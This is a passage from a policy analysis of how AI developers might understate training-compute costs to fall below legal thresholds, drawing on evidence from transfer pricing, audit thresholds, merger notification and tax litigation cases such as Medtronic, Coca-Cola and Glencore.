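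A fixed median would be wrong for some companies. A startup that rented its chips from an unrelated company for $1.10 would have to report $1.70. In tax that would be a serious objection, because the startup would be taxed on the wrong amount of profit. The objection is weaker here, because paying less for chips doesn't make the model less powerful.

A single law can also fix a point more freely than a tax system can. The OECD rejects dividing a group's profits by formula partly because companies could be taxed twice on the same income unless countries agreed on the formula. There is no comparable problem if California and New York value a training run differently. A developer might have to follow one state's rules and not the other's, which is already common.

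Requiring the median doesn't settle who chooses the contracts. If each developer could pick its own nine, the median would be only as reliable as the developer's choices.

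## Evidence that firms shade the values they report

A developer near a cost threshold could shade its compute costs, which means reporting a value somewhat below the one the evidence best supports. It could choose a low price index, assume a long hardware life or drop an unfavorable contract from a comparison. There is no evidence yet from AI law on how many developers would do this, because neither SB 1047 nor New York's price test has produced reported compute costs that researchers could check.

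Companies in other fields have faced similar choices for decades, and economists have measured what two groups of them do. Multinationals set the prices at which their own subsidiaries trade, and firms near a regulatory threshold can often partly control which side they fall on.

### Internal prices and taxes

A company may set a low internal price for reasons other than tax, such as helping its subsidiary sell more or avoiding adding one profit margin on top of another. To detect tax avoidance, researchers therefore measure how much the gap between internal and outside prices changes with the tax rate in the buyer's country.

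*Transfer Pricing by U.S.-Based Multinational Firms* (Bernard, Jensen and Schott, 2006) uses customs records of US exports from 1993 to 2000 to compare the prices a company charged related and unrelated buyers for the same product, sent to the same country in the same month by the same mode of transport. Unrelated buyers were charged 43% more on average. Tax probably explains only a minor part of that gap, since each one-point drop in the foreign tax rate widened it by 0.56% to 0.66%.

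The gap also depended heavily on the product, averaging 8.8% for commodities and 66.7% for differentiated goods, which vary from seller to seller and so have no obvious market price. An H100-hour from a small cloud company is fairly close to a commodity, but five months on a 20,000-chip cluster and an hour on a chip that only its designer uses are more like differentiated goods.

In US export statistics, two companies are related if one owns at least 10% of the other. Amazon's stake in Anthropic may reach 12%, so the two could count as related under that definition even though Amazon isn't an affiliate.

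Davies, Martin and colleagues (2014), in *Knocking on Tax Haven's Door*, studied the 1999 exports of about 67,000 French firms to 45 countries. They tested whether the prices a firm charged its own affiliates for a product fell more in low-tax countries than the prices it charged unrelated buyers. Prices also vary with distance, tariffs and the wealth of the buyer's country, so the researchers allowed each of these to affect the two kinds of prices differently.

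Internal prices were about 11% below outside prices in ten tax havens, including Switzerland, Ireland and Singapore. The researchers found almost no sign of tax avoidance elsewhere. The gap was clear among the largest quarter of multinationals but absent among the smallest quarter. It was also absent for goods traded on organised exchanges, although only about 12,000 of the 735,000 observations covered such goods, too few to rule out a small effect.

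About 2,500 firms sold goods to their own affiliates in the ten havens, but 450 of them made 90% of the sales and 25 made almost half. Davies and colleagues estimate that the low prices cost France €340 million, about 1% of its corporate tax revenue, and suggest that tax officials concentrate on those few firms. The advice is sensible, but the sales figures measure only how much firms traded, and the estimate of lost revenue applies the average price gap to every firm, so neither identifies which firms set false prices.

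Danish data let researchers follow firms over time. Cristea and Nguyen (2013), in *Transfer Pricing by Multinational Firms*, looked at exporters that acquired an affiliate in a country where they already sold goods. Their method makes three comparisons:

1. They compare the exporter's prices in that country before and after it gained the affiliate.
2. They subtract the price change over the same period for exporters without an affiliate there, which removes general market movements.
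3. They compare the result across countries with different tax rates. Owning an affiliate may change prices for ordinary business reasons, but those reasons should not depend on the tax rate.

Firms with affiliates in a country charged 5.7% less for every ten percentage points by which its tax rate fell below Denmark's. Firms that had newly set up an affiliate charged 9.1% less. The average low-tax country in the sample was only 6.1 points below Denmark, so these newer entrants typically cut prices by about 5.6%.

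Cristea and Nguyen also argue that a multinational has a reason to lower its outside prices, because a tax official will compare them with the internal ones. If so, studies that measure only the gap between the two understate the manipulation. This remains a prediction, because the Danish records don't show which buyers were affiliates, so the researchers could observe only an average of both prices. A cloud company with its own AI lab would have the same reason to offer outsiders a few cheap contracts.

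The studies disagree about the effect of ordinary tax differences. In the French study, the effect of tax rates faded once tax havens were separated out, which the Danish study did not do. All three studies also measure price as value divided by quantity, so a firm that sends its affiliates plainer versions of a product may appear to underprice them. Together, the studies suggest that large firms shade prices by about 5% to 11% when the reward is good and there is no public price to compare against.

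### Why a threshold changes the calculation

Davies and colleagues model a firm that pays to disguise a false price. It pays a fixed cost for setting up the arrangement, plus a cost for accountants and possible fines that rises ever faster as the gap from the market price grows. Leaving the fixed cost aside, the firm widens the gap until one more cent costs as much as it saves:

tax saved by one more cent per unit × units sold = added cost of disguising that cent

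The fixed cost explains why firms ignore small tax differences. Such costs can arise without fraud. Davies and colleagues cite work showing that firms behave similarly when choosing among legal pricing methods.

Under a threshold, a lower price saves nothing unless it brings the run below the line. For the base run, a developer gains from shading if:

value of escaping the duties > fixed cost + cost of disguising the gap between the fair price and $1.42

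This predicts that firms will shade heavily if their true values are just above a threshold and not at all if they are far above it. If firms behave this way, an unusual number of them should report values slightly below the threshold.

### Spanish firms and the €6 million line

Spain's tax authority has a special unit for firms with more than €6 million in yearly revenue. Firms above and below that threshold face the same tax rates and paperwork, but the unit has more auditors per firm, and they are better qualified. The only benefit of staying below €6 million is therefore less scrutiny, which makes this the closest available parallel to an AI law that adds audits above a set sum.

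Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, examined the accounts of about 285,000 firms with revenue between €3 million and €9 million from 1995 to 2007. They drew a smooth curve through the number of firms at each revenue level, ignoring the levels near the line, and used it to estimate how many firms would have been there without the special unit. They then converted the excess below the line into euros:

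average cut in reported revenue = excess firms below the line ÷ firms expected per euro of revenue at the line

The average cut in reported revenue was €94,000, or 1.6%, including firms that didn't react at all. Firms that did react cut their reported revenue by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000, or 4.6% to 8.7%. The lower estimate implies that about two-thirds of the firms with a reason to report revenue below the threshold stayed above it.

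Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez conclude that at least some firms were misreporting, rather than staying small by turning away customers. Average spending on materials, as a share of revenue, dropped sharply at the threshold, while the share spent on wages rose. Firms that had only produced less would not create that pattern. The researchers can't tell which firms misreported, because nobody observes a firm's true revenue.

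The firms seem to have cared more about avoiding the auditors than about getting a lower tax rate. Spain also offered small firms a corporate tax rate five percentage points lower, but the researchers found no clustering below the revenue limit for that benefit. Clustering at the €6 million line was strongest in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as metal manufacturing, and weakest among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Auditors can check invoices for sales to businesses against the buyers' records, so closer monitoring threatens those sellers more. By the same logic, developers would have a stronger reason to stay under an AI law's threshold if the law's audits were effective.

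If AI developers shaded their reported costs by the same 4.6% to 8.7% of the threshold, a base run with a fair price of up to about $1.49 to $1.55 per chip-hour could escape a $100 million test. Developers might be able to shade more than this, because they would only need to find a lower price they could defend, while the Spanish firms had to hide actual sales.

The Spanish result shows that firms shade revenue too, so developers could also game revenue tests such as the one in SB 53. An AI company with $500 million in sales probably has less freedom to shade its revenue than a Spanish firm with €6 million, because more outsiders examine its accounts.

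### Deals just below the merger-notification line

American merger law is even closer to SB 1047 because it sometimes lets the company value its own transaction. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify two federal agencies before completing a deal above a set value. A change in 2000 set this threshold at $50 million, and it now rises most years. The agencies have up to 30 days for a first review.

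In *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2023), Kepler, Naiker and Stewart counted US deals from 2001 to 2019 by value and found 28% to 45% more than expected just below the notification threshold. There was no excess among hotel and real estate deals, which are always exempt, or at the following year's threshold, which did not yet apply. The cluster also moved with the threshold each year, according to the researchers' 2021 summary of the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, so a preference for round numbers would not explain it.

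The contracts suggest that buyers kept the stated price down by compensating sellers in other ways. Deals just below the threshold more often included an earnout, a later payment that depends on how the acquired company performs. In these deals, buyers of private companies also paid lower premiums and more often gave the seller's chief executive a job or extended its directors' insurance. A developer that gives its compute supplier warrants in exchange for a lower price would keep the stated price down in much the same way.

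Kepler and colleagues can show that too many deals fall below the threshold, but not that any particular deal belongs above it. The effect on enforcement also looks modest. They estimate that the agencies would have opened 4% to 6% more in-depth investigations if they had reviewed the suspicious deals. Where legislators set the threshold can matter much more than how firms behave near it. When Congress raised it from $15 million to $50 million, notifications fell by 79% over three years.

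Manipulation also seems to require a value that outsiders can't easily check. *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes* considers it unlikely in purchases of listed companies, presumably because their shares have a public price.

### Who sets the value, and what counts as avoidance

An earnout can leave the price of a deal unknown when the companies sign it. In that case the merger rules use fair market value, which the buyer's board must determine in good faith within a 60-day window. Buyers of assets must also determine fair market value, but they use the agreed price if it is higher. In a 2006 reply to a lawyer, FTC staff wrote that a buyer's board could delegate the valuation to anyone and need not formally approve the result, though it remained responsible. In another inquiry to the FTC, a board had asked its outside accounting firm for the valuation, and the firm's figure was below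 the $59.8 million threshold then in force.

The "good faith" standard mainly concerns whether the board believed its figure, so it is somewhat looser than SB 1047's "reasonably assessed". But under both rules, the party that produces the value benefits if it is low.

A separate rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), covers deals that companies arrange to escape notification. Officials disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to the substance of the transaction. After a case against Canon and Toshiba, the FTC warned that companies could face substantial penalties even if the device only delayed a filing. A company that pays out its spare cash as a special dividend shortly before a sale is worth less to the buyer, which can bring the price below the notification threshold.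 FTC staff have withdrawn advice from 2003 that special dividends could never be avoidance devices.

The rule requires officials to show that a deal was structured to avoid filing, and companies can usually offer another reason. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips. Instead of buying the company, Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to its technology and agreed to hire its key employees, and the two apparently made no HSR filing. Nvidia may have wanted only the licence and the employees, or the deal may have been an acquisition in another form.

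An avoidance rule is also a poor fit for shading, because a board that picks the low end of an honest range hasn't created a device for avoidance. Deals clustered below the threshold while the rule was in force, so it didn't stop the practice, although there might have been more clustering without it.

Some values fall below a threshold even when firms don't shade them. US merger law also has a test based on the book value of assets, and accounting standards exclude most intangible assets from book value. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, find that thousands of purchases of companies rich in such assets went unreported as a result. An actual-cost test for compute would similarly leave out most of the cost of designing a chip.

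### Are frontier developers too large for this to matter?

The most expensive training run known in July 2026 cost about $400 million, so its developer would have to cut the reported cost by 75% to get under $100 million. Shading of 5% to 11% would fall far short, and even the 67% gap that Bernard and colleagues found for differentiated goods would leave the cost at $240 million. An imputed-cost test would start from a higher figure, because it uses rental prices.

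So the largest developers can't escape an imputed-cost test by reporting lower prices, and its defenders can fairly say so. Under an actual-cost test, however, the choice of valuation method matters far more than shading. Performing 10^26 operations on Google's Ironwood chips costs roughly $26 million, including servers and networks. A company with chips that cheap could train with between three and four times as many operations for under $100 million while reporting its costs honestly.

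A developer far above the threshold would still have a reason to understate its compute cost if its fines depended on the cost it reported, as they did under New York's A6453.

The table shows how much different developers would have to cut their figures. The last two rows are invented cases.

| Case | Threshold | Starting figure | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most expensive known run, July 2026 | $100 million | $400 million | 75% |
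| Base run at SemiAnalysis' composite price | $100 million | $198 million | 49% |
| Base run in 8-bit at Ornn's May peak price | $100 million | $112 million | 11% |
| Lab near the FRONTIER Act's lower spending tier | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | 5% |
| Small distilled model at $2 an hour | $5 million | $5.06 million | 1% |

New entrants are the most obvious group near the $100 million line. A company whose first large model was the 8-bit base run could have come in under $100 million in 2026 just by choosing a different index.

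Distillers would have been close to a threshold more often, because the signed RAISE text set theirs at $5 million. The table's example, a model with 40 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 2.5 million chip-hours, so taking two cents off the hourly price would be just about enough to exempt it. Large developers also make small models like this, so the objection that they spend far too much on training to be near a threshold doesn't apply to all their models.

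Fine-tuners could have gained little by shading their reported costs under SB 1047's main $10 million test, which had no effect at realistic prices. They had more to gain where the $10 million figure helped decide whether a modified copy of a model counted as a derivative. A fine-tuning run of 5 million chip-hours costs $10.5 million at $2.10 an hour and $9.5 million at $1.90, so the choice of price could have changed the copy's status.

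Companies near a higher tier can be very large. If compute makes up 60% of spending at the $1.05 billion lab in the table, the lab could avoid the FRONTIER Act's heavier duties by reporting a compute price about 8% lower. Shading of that size is within the range that economists have found elsewhere.

### What might stop them

Being well known doesn't seem to have made firms more careful about the values they report. The French price gaps were largest among the largest firms, and listed companies buying small private ones were 31% more likely than other buyers to land just below the merger threshold. This may be because few outsiders ever see an internal price or a board's valuation. Reputation probably still matters to the best-known AI labs, since a company that sells itself as careful would be embarrassed if a newspaper reported that it had set its prices to avoid a safety law.

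Whistleblowers are a more direct threat, since engineers know how many chip-hours a run used and finance staff know what the company paid. Economists have argued that firms with many employees find it harder to cheat because any one of them might talk. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez tested a version of this and found no significant tendency for industries with larger firms to cluster less, though their comparison covered only 16 industries and so is weak evidence. A bigger difficulty is that an employee may have nothing improper to report. Deleting 20 million chip-hours from a log is plainly a lie, but a firm that chooses the cheaper of two published indices is making a kind of judgement that the law requires firms to make.

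Public cost estimates would make it hard to hide a very large run. If outside researchers estimated that a model cost $400 million and its developer had treated it as exempt, an attorney general would have good reason to ask questions. Such estimates are too rough to settle a close case, such as whether a run cost $97 million or $105 million. They are least useful for newcomers and distillers, whose models attract less attention and whose costs are closest to the threshold.

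The best evidence that firms can be deterred from shading values comes from kidney dialysis. Kepler and colleagues cite a study by the economist Thomas Wollmann that found no clustering of dialysis mergers below the notification line. Wollmann attributes this to the legal risk of deliberately avoiding notification. This is only one industry, and its companies may have had other reasons not to shade. But they faced the same notification line and valuation rules as other firms, so self-valuation doesn't always lead to shading.

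## How tax authorities audit and litigate internal prices

Tax authorities enforce the arm's-length principle with specialist staff and legal powers to demand records. Their experience shows how much work and time it takes to enforce a price test, and how often courts uphold the results.

### From tax return to courtroom

Suppose a US cloud company rents the base run's 70.2 million chip-hours to an affiliated AI lab in a low-tax country for $1.10 each, or $77 million in total. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will look at this rent only if something in the company's tax return stands out. Companies must list their dealings with foreign affiliates, and groups with at least $850 million in yearly revenue also report their profits, staff and tax for each country. Large profits in a country with few employees are a typical warning sign. Chile's tax authority uses data analytics and risk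 assessments to choose cases, according to KPMG's *Chile* (2026).

The auditors begin with the company's transfer pricing file, which describes each affiliate's role, the pricing method and the comparables. The file can protect the company from penalties only if the company hands it over within 30 days of a request. The cloud company's file might rely on a few cheap contracts from small providers as comparables.

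Auditors then request contracts, accounts and internal emails, and interview managers and engineers. If the company refuses, the IRS can issue a summons and ask a court to enforce it. The IRS ordinarily has three years after a company files its return to demand more tax. In big cases the company often agrees to extend the deadline, because otherwise the IRS might immediately demand the highest amount it can justify.

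Meanwhile, the authority's economists look for their own comparables. If they settled on the nine contracts from the earlier example, the accepted range would be $1.35 to $2.20 and the median $1.70. A rent of $1.10 is below the range, so the IRS would propose raising it to $1.70. That would add $42 million to the cloud company's income and about $8.8 million to its tax.

Tax officials see many private contracts, but they can rarely use one company's confidential data in a case against another. Under the OECD's guidelines, it is unfair to base an adjustment on data that the company being audited can't see and respond to. Officials therefore often rely on public databases even when they have better evidence in their own files.

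A company that disagrees with the proposed adjustment can take it to the IRS's independent appeals office, which settles cases by weighing each side's chances in court. If a tax treaty covers the two countries, the company can also ask their tax authorities to agree on one price, so that they don't both tax the same profit. If the dispute isn't settled, the IRS issues a formal notice, and the company has 90 days to go to the US Tax Court without paying the disputed tax first. There, it has to show that the adjustment was arbitrary, capricious or unreasonable. Either side can then appeal the ruling to a federal appeals court.

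### Time, staff and money

The UK tax authority, HMRC, settled 143 transfer pricing enquiries in the year to March 2025, according to its *Transfer Pricing and Diverted Profits Tax statistics* (2026). These enquiries had lasted 41 months on average. HMRC's transfer pricing work brought in £3.39 billion that year, nearly twice the £1.79 billion of the year before. It had 392 full-time-equivalent staff working on multinationals' international tax, three fewer than a year earlier, so a few large settlements probably explain most of the increase.

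The income is about £8.6 million per post. That overstates what each person achieves, because other specialists help with these cases, but it suggests the work brings in many times what it costs. Chile's cases are much smaller. KPMG reports that the country completed 125 audits in 2025 and collected nearly $103 million from them, an average of about $822,000 per audit.

Disputes between countries usually start after an audit produces an adjustment, so they add to the wait. Transfer pricing disputes under tax treaties took 30.9 months on average in 2024, compared with 24.5 months for other treaty disputes (OECD, 2025). Countries fully resolved 76% of all cases they closed and ended only 4% without an agreement. Only Switzerland, Spain and Denmark met the 24-month target for transfer pricing, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OECD’s Tax Dispute Resolution Programs Are a Welcome First Step*. American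 cases took 39.6 months in 2024, up from 28.5 in 2023, according to EY's *OECD's 2024 Mutual Agreement Procedure statistics show increase in US cases closed* (2025).

British treaty disputes took 25.8 months on average. A company that went through an average enquiry and then an average treaty dispute would wait about five and a half years for an answer.

### Medtronic and the search for a comparable

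Medtronic, an American company, makes heart devices through a subsidiary in Puerto Rico. The subsidiary pays its parent a royalty for patents and know-how, and a low royalty leaves more profit in Puerto Rico. The IRS decided that the royalty for 2005 and 2006 was too low and demanded nearly $1.4 billion in extra tax.

Medtronic defended its royalty by citing a patent licence it had granted a competitor, Siemens Pacesetter. The IRS instead compared the profits of Medtronic's Puerto Rican subsidiary with those of other manufacturers, as Mondaq's *Still Fourth Down and Goal for Medtronic Transfer Pricing Case* explains. In 2016 the Tax Court accepted the Pacesetter licence, with adjustments. An appeals court, the Eighth Circuit, threw out that decision in 2018 because the Tax Court had not made enough findings to show that the licence was comparable, according to the history in the Eighth Circuit's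 *Medtronic, Inc, etc. v. CIR*. The licence came from a lawsuit settlement and covered patents, whereas the subsidiary also received know-how and regulatory approvals.

In 2022 the Tax Court rejected both sides' methods and combined parts of each into its own three-step method, which gave the US parent about 69% of the profit. On 3 September 2025 the Eighth Circuit ruled that neither the Pacesetter licence nor the Tax Court's method could set the royalty, according to EY's *Eighth Circuit sends Medtronic case back to the US Tax Court* (2025). The Tax Court must now decide whether reliable adjustments could make the IRS's profit comparison work. The case was still unresolved at the start of 2026, nearly 20 years after the tax years in dispute.

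Those adjustments may be no easier to agree on than the comparable was. Bloomberg Tax's *Medtronic Ruling Shows Risks of 'Check-the-Box' Transfer Pricing* reports that experts' estimates of the Puerto Rican subsidiary's product liability risk differed about tenfold. A similar disagreement could easily decide whether an AI law applies. Suppose a compute contract priced at $1.70 an hour includes protection against outages, which one expert values at 3 cents an hour and another at 30 cents. With that protection subtracted, the base run costs $117 million by the first estimate and $98 million by the second.

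### Coca-Cola and the abandoned formula

Coca-Cola's foreign affiliates make the concentrate that bottlers turn into drinks, and they pay the US parent to use its brands and formulas. After an audit of the years 1987 to 1995, the company and the IRS settled on a formula known as 10-50-50. An affiliate kept 10% of its sales and split the remaining profit equally with the parent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Do Investors Understand the Stakes of Coca-Cola’s $18B Tax Case?* For example, an affiliate with $100 million in sales and $80 million in profit would keep $10 million plus half of the other $70 million, or $45 million.

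Coca-Cola kept using the formula, and the IRS accepted it for more than a decade. But for 2007 to 2009, the IRS dropped it and compared the affiliates' profits with those of independent Coca-Cola bottlers, according to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit weighs Coca-Cola, IRS clash over transfer pricing methodology change*. If bottlers' returns implied a profit of $12 million for the affiliate in the example, the parent's share would rise from $35 million to $68 million.

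In 2020, the Tax Court sided with the IRS on adding about $9 billion to Coca-Cola's income, and it entered its final decision in August 2024 (Wolters Kluwer, *Will Coca-Cola’s $9 Billion Transfer Pricing Tax Court Loss Be Overturned*). Coca-Cola then had to pay $6 billion in tax and interest. Bloomberg Tax's *DOJ Urges Coca-Cola Court Against Relying on 3M Tax Dispute Win* (2026) reports that the company could owe another $14 billion, mostly because the same method would raise its tax for later years.

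The company calls the change a "classic bait and switch". The text of the 1996 settlement favors the IRS, since it fixed the method only for years up to 1995. For later years, it protected Coca-Cola from penalties if the company kept using the formula, but did not require the IRS to keep accepting it. Still, Coca-Cola had passed several audits with that method and had good reason to expect the next one to go the same way. Judges at the Eleventh Circuit questioned both sides in late June 2026 about whether the IRS had acted arbitrarily (Law360's *11th Circ. Judges Question Coke's View Of IRS As Arbitrary*). No ruling had appeared by early December.

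Companies also challenge the IRS's regulations themselves. In October 2025 the Eighth Circuit ruled that the IRS could not tax the manufacturer 3M on royalties that foreign law prohibited its subsidiary from paying, even though IRS regulations allowed the tax. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Eighth Circuit Reverses Tax Court in 3M* (2025) describes the ruling as one of the first to apply *Loper Bright*, the 2024 Supreme Court decision that ended courts' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Coca-Cola has cited the 3M ruling in its appeal. Meta, an AI developer, is also challenging IRS regulations as it contests a tax bill of nearly $16 billion, according to Law360's *IRS Defends Regs In Meta's Fight Against $16B Tax Bill*. If a federal AI agency wrote rules for pricing compute, developers could challenge them in the same way.

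### Glencore and the choice of formula

The mining group Glencore owned an Australian mine that sold all its copper concentrate, a partly processed ore, to the group's Swiss parent. International Tax Review's *Australia* explains that the contracts started from the public price of copper on the London Metal Exchange. But a buyer of concentrate still has to smelt and refine it, so the parties need a formula for deducting those costs.

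Some contracts deduct the current market charge for smelting and refining. Others, called price-sharing agreements, deduct a fixed percentage of the copper price. In February 2007 the mine and its parent agreed on a 23% deduction. At a copper price of $7,000 a tonne, the mine would receive $5,390 for each tonne of copper in its concentrate. With a hypothetical market charge of 10% of the price, it would receive $6,300 under the first type of contract.

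The Australian Taxation Office recalculated the mine's income for 2007 to 2009 as if it had used market charges. *Glencore Wins Appeal In $67M Australian Copper Tax Dispute* (Parker, 2020) reports that $67.4 million was in dispute. Federal Court of Australia records show that the trial took 11 days in December 2018 and led to a 405-paragraph judgment. Glencore won the trial and, on 6 November 2020, the appeal, except on a minor point about freight. International Tax Review's *Glencore wins landmark Australian transfer pricing case over ATO* reports that two of the appeal judges wrote that the "real contest" was over which expert to prefer.

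Unrelated miners also used price-sharing agreements, so the courts would not let officials replace Glencore's contract with a different type. The majority worried that companies would face an "impossible burden" if officials could "find someone, somewhere, to disagree" with a price years after the deal (PwC's *ATO loses transfer pricing appeal* (2020)). The case ended in 2021, when Australia's High Court declined to hear it. The result might be different for later years, because a 2013 law gave Australian officials more power to disregard the contract a group has signed.

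The product of Glencore's mine had a trusted public price, which compute lacks, yet Glencore and the tax authority still fought for years over how to use it. An AI lab and its sister cloud company could similarly choose between fixing the rent for a year at $1.38 an hour and tying it to an index that averages $1.70 during the run. If unrelated labs sign both kinds of contract, a court that followed the Glencore decision would probably accept either. The base run would cost $97 million at the fixed rent or $119 million at the indexed rent.

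### Records, penalties and paying first

US law encourages companies to keep good records by offering protection from penalties. A company owes an extra 20% of the underpaid tax if an internal price was at least double the correct price or no more than half of it. The penalty also applies if a year's corrections exceed $5 million or 10% of the company's gross receipts, whichever is less. The penalty is 40% if the price was at least four times the correct price or no more than a quarter of it, or if the corrections exceed $20 million or 20% of gross receipts, whichever is less.

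The cloud company that charged $1.10 instead of $1.70 would face the 40% penalty rate because its correction was $42 million, so it would owe a penalty of about $3.5 million on top of the $8.8 million in tax. It could avoid the penalty, though not the tax, if by the time it filed its return it had prepared documents showing that it had reasonably chosen and applied its pricing method.

Requiring the file in advance prevents a company from inventing its reasons after an audit begins. But the defence depends on whether the company's reasoning was sensible, so it can be wrong by tens of millions of dollars and pay no penalty. Penalties for large errors would also miss many of the small errors that matter most near a threshold, where a difference of one cent an hour can decide whether the law applies.

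The UK created a separate diverted profits tax for companies that use contrived arrangements to move profits abroad. HMRC can issue a notice that requires the company to pay within 30 days, at a higher rate than ordinary corporation tax. The company can appeal only after a 15-month review, and because it must pay first, delay costs it money instead of helping it.

Between April 2019 and March 2025, the diverted profits tax raised £608 million, while settled investigations into diverted profits brought in £4.7 billion of other tax. HMRC says the threat of the tax's higher rate encouraged companies to settle. That seems plausible, although some of them would have settled anyway. Similar rules within ordinary corporation tax replaced the diverted profits tax for accounting periods beginning in 2026 or later.

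HMRC also writes to companies it suspects and invites them to correct their own tax. About three quarters of the large businesses it targeted have done so. These cases have taken 23 months on average, and the programme has secured more than £872 million since 2019. They are probably quicker partly because the most stubborn companies refuse to take part.

### Agreements made beforehand

An advance pricing agreement avoids most of these arguments by settling the pricing method beforehand, usually for about five tax years. The company describes its business and proposes a method, then negotiates with officials over the comparables and adjustments. The price can still change from year to year, as long as the company follows the agreed method.

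Companies request advance pricing agreements faster than the IRS can complete them. The IRS completed 156 in 2023, 142 in 2024 and 110 in 2025, and the staff of the office that handles them fell from 126 to 108 in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). Thirty of the 108 are economists (IRS, 2026). RSM's *APMA issues annual APA report* (2026) gives a median wait of 41.6 months, up from 33.5 the year before, with 622 requests pending. At the 2025 rate, clearing them would take more than five and a half years even with no new requests.

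HMRC is no faster, taking an average of 43.9 months to complete the 26 agreements it reached in the year to March 2025. One reason is that it prefers to negotiate jointly with the other countries involved, which an AI regulator would not need to do. But HMRC has also been slow with agreements on loans between affiliates, which normally involve no other country. The average time for those has ranged from 21.7 to 58 months since 2019, although some years had only a handful of cases.

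### Chile's reform

In 2011 Chile began building almost all of the system described here. A law that took effect in 2012 required multinationals to report all their transactions with foreign affiliates and the pricing methods they used, and made companies responsible for justifying their prices. The tax authority doubled its number of transfer pricing experts and increased its audits from 7 in 2010 to an average of 54 a year from 2012 to 2015. *The Race Between Tax Enforcement and Tax Planning* (Bustos, Pomeranz and colleagues, 2022) used tax and customs records to test whether these measures worked.

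To confirm that there was a problem to solve, they first compared each company's payments to affiliates with its payments to unrelated firms in the same country. When a country's tax rate was one percentage point lower, Chilean multinationals paid their affiliates there about 5% more, but payments to unrelated firms hardly changed. The pattern was strongest for royalties and services, which rarely have a clear market price.

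If the reform had worked, payments to affiliates would have become less sensitive to tax rates. The best estimate is that they became slightly more sensitive, though that change could be due to chance. Even at the end of the 95% confidence interval most favourable to the reform, the extra payment for each percentage point of tax fell only from 4.9% to 4.2%. Trade in goods showed no improvement either.

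Bustos and colleagues also compared the tax paid by 2,755 multinationals with that of 11,333 Chilean firms that traded or made payments abroad but had no foreign affiliates. After adjusting for size and other differences, they estimated that the reform changed multinationals' tax payments by between −0.18% and +0.58%, depending on the years included. None of the estimates was statistically significant. An earlier study had estimated Chile's losses from profit shifting at about 20% of multinationals' corporate tax, so stopping a tenth of it would have raised their payments by about 2%.

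The reform had a much clearer effect on the advisory industry. The Big Four accounting firms told the researchers that they had 8 transfer pricing specialists in Chile before the reform and 95 three years after it. Online career profiles show a rise from 9 to 67, with no similar growth among other tax consultants. The firms could expand quickly because the new rules followed international standards, which let them bring in experts from countries such as Argentina and Colombia.

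Consultants said in interviews that compliance work led to work on avoiding tax. Companies hired them to complete the new forms, and organising a company's internal transactions showed them where it might save money. Many advised clients to concentrate shared services in fewer countries. Tax records fit this account, since the number of countries where multinationals paid affiliates fell by 36%, with no decline among tax havens. One consultant said prices are hard to justify after an audit starts, but "not a problem" if the company plans its reasons in advance.

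Bustos and colleagues summarise the contest in a model. With its algebra put into words, it says:

gap between reported and true profit rate = (advisers' skill ÷ strength of enforcement) × (group's average tax rate − local tax rate)

If enforcement doubles and the advisers' skill doubles too, the gap stays the same. New paperwork requirements can widen it because companies respond by hiring better advisers, while stronger penalties narrow it. In Chile, most auditors who left the tax authority joined the Big Four accounting firms. One interviewee said that the person who wrote the new regulation had also joined one, for a very high salary.

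The study's data end in 2015, when many of the new audits may still have been open, and its interview evidence comes from only 20 conversations. But a deterrent should start to work before the audits finish, and adding audit-related payments didn't substantially change the result. Other countries have also seen growth in advisers. *Do Transfer Pricing Reforms Lead to a Boom in Tax Consultants?* (Pomeranz and Suárez Serrato, 2025) covers Chile, Colombia, Spain and Uruguay and finds substantial increases after reforms.

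Evidence from Europe is more encouraging. Lohse and Riedel, cited in a 2023 draft by Bustos and colleagues, found that European multinationals' reported earnings were less sensitive to tax rates in countries that required transfer pricing documents. Their study covered many countries, but those with document rules may also have had stronger tax authorities, so it is harder to attribute the difference to the rules. The draft also cites Wier, who found no significant fall in mispricing after a similar reform in South Africa.

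Audits can bring in a lot of money even if the rules don't change how most companies behave. HMRC's £3.39 billion came largely from companies it had examined, while the Chilean study covered all large and medium-sized multinationals, including the many that nobody audited. For an AI law, collecting money from a few companies afterwards would be a poor substitute for getting the rest to comply.

### How a compute regulator's position differs

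An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to watch than a tax authority does. Chile alone has about 5,500 multinationals, each with many kinds of internal transactions, whereas few developers can afford a training run near 10^26 operations. The regulator could examine every run near the threshold rather than a sample, and would price much the same product each time.

A compute regulator could also measure compute physically. Nobody can directly measure how much a brand name contributed to a subsidiary's profit, but a training run uses a known number of chips and a great deal of electricity. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the base run uses about 98 gigawatt-hours. A developer that reported half its true chip-hours would have trouble reconciling that figure with its electricity bill. Electricity records don't establish the right price per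 chip-hour, though, and the tax disputes began over prices.

Tax authorities are short of staff, but they probably have more than the office that would enforce the FRONTIER Act would have. The IRS employs 30 economists on advance agreements alone, while that office would have no dedicated funding. Large developers could also hire the accounting firms that multinationals use. A 2013 British parliamentary report, which Bustos and colleagues quote, found that the Big Four had four times as many transfer pricing staff as HMRC.

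A regulator would also have less price data than tax authorities, since the contracts that best match a frontier training run are few and private. If it obtained and used them, it would face the same fairness problem that tax officials face with secret comparables. Removing the names might not help, since the size of a contract for 30,000 chips could be enough to identify the buyer.

The greatest disadvantage is that tax authorities are slow, and a developer needs an answer before training starts. The table shows how many base runs one cluster could complete, at about 4.8 months each, in the time a tax authority took to reach its answer.

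| Procedure | Typical time | Base runs completed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| UK advance pricing agreement | 43.9 months | 9 |
| US advance pricing agreement (median) | 41.6 months | 8 |
| UK transfer pricing enquiry | 41.0 months | 8 |
| Treaty dispute over transfer pricing, worldwide | 30.9 months | 6 |
| UK invitation to correct past tax | 23 months | 4 |

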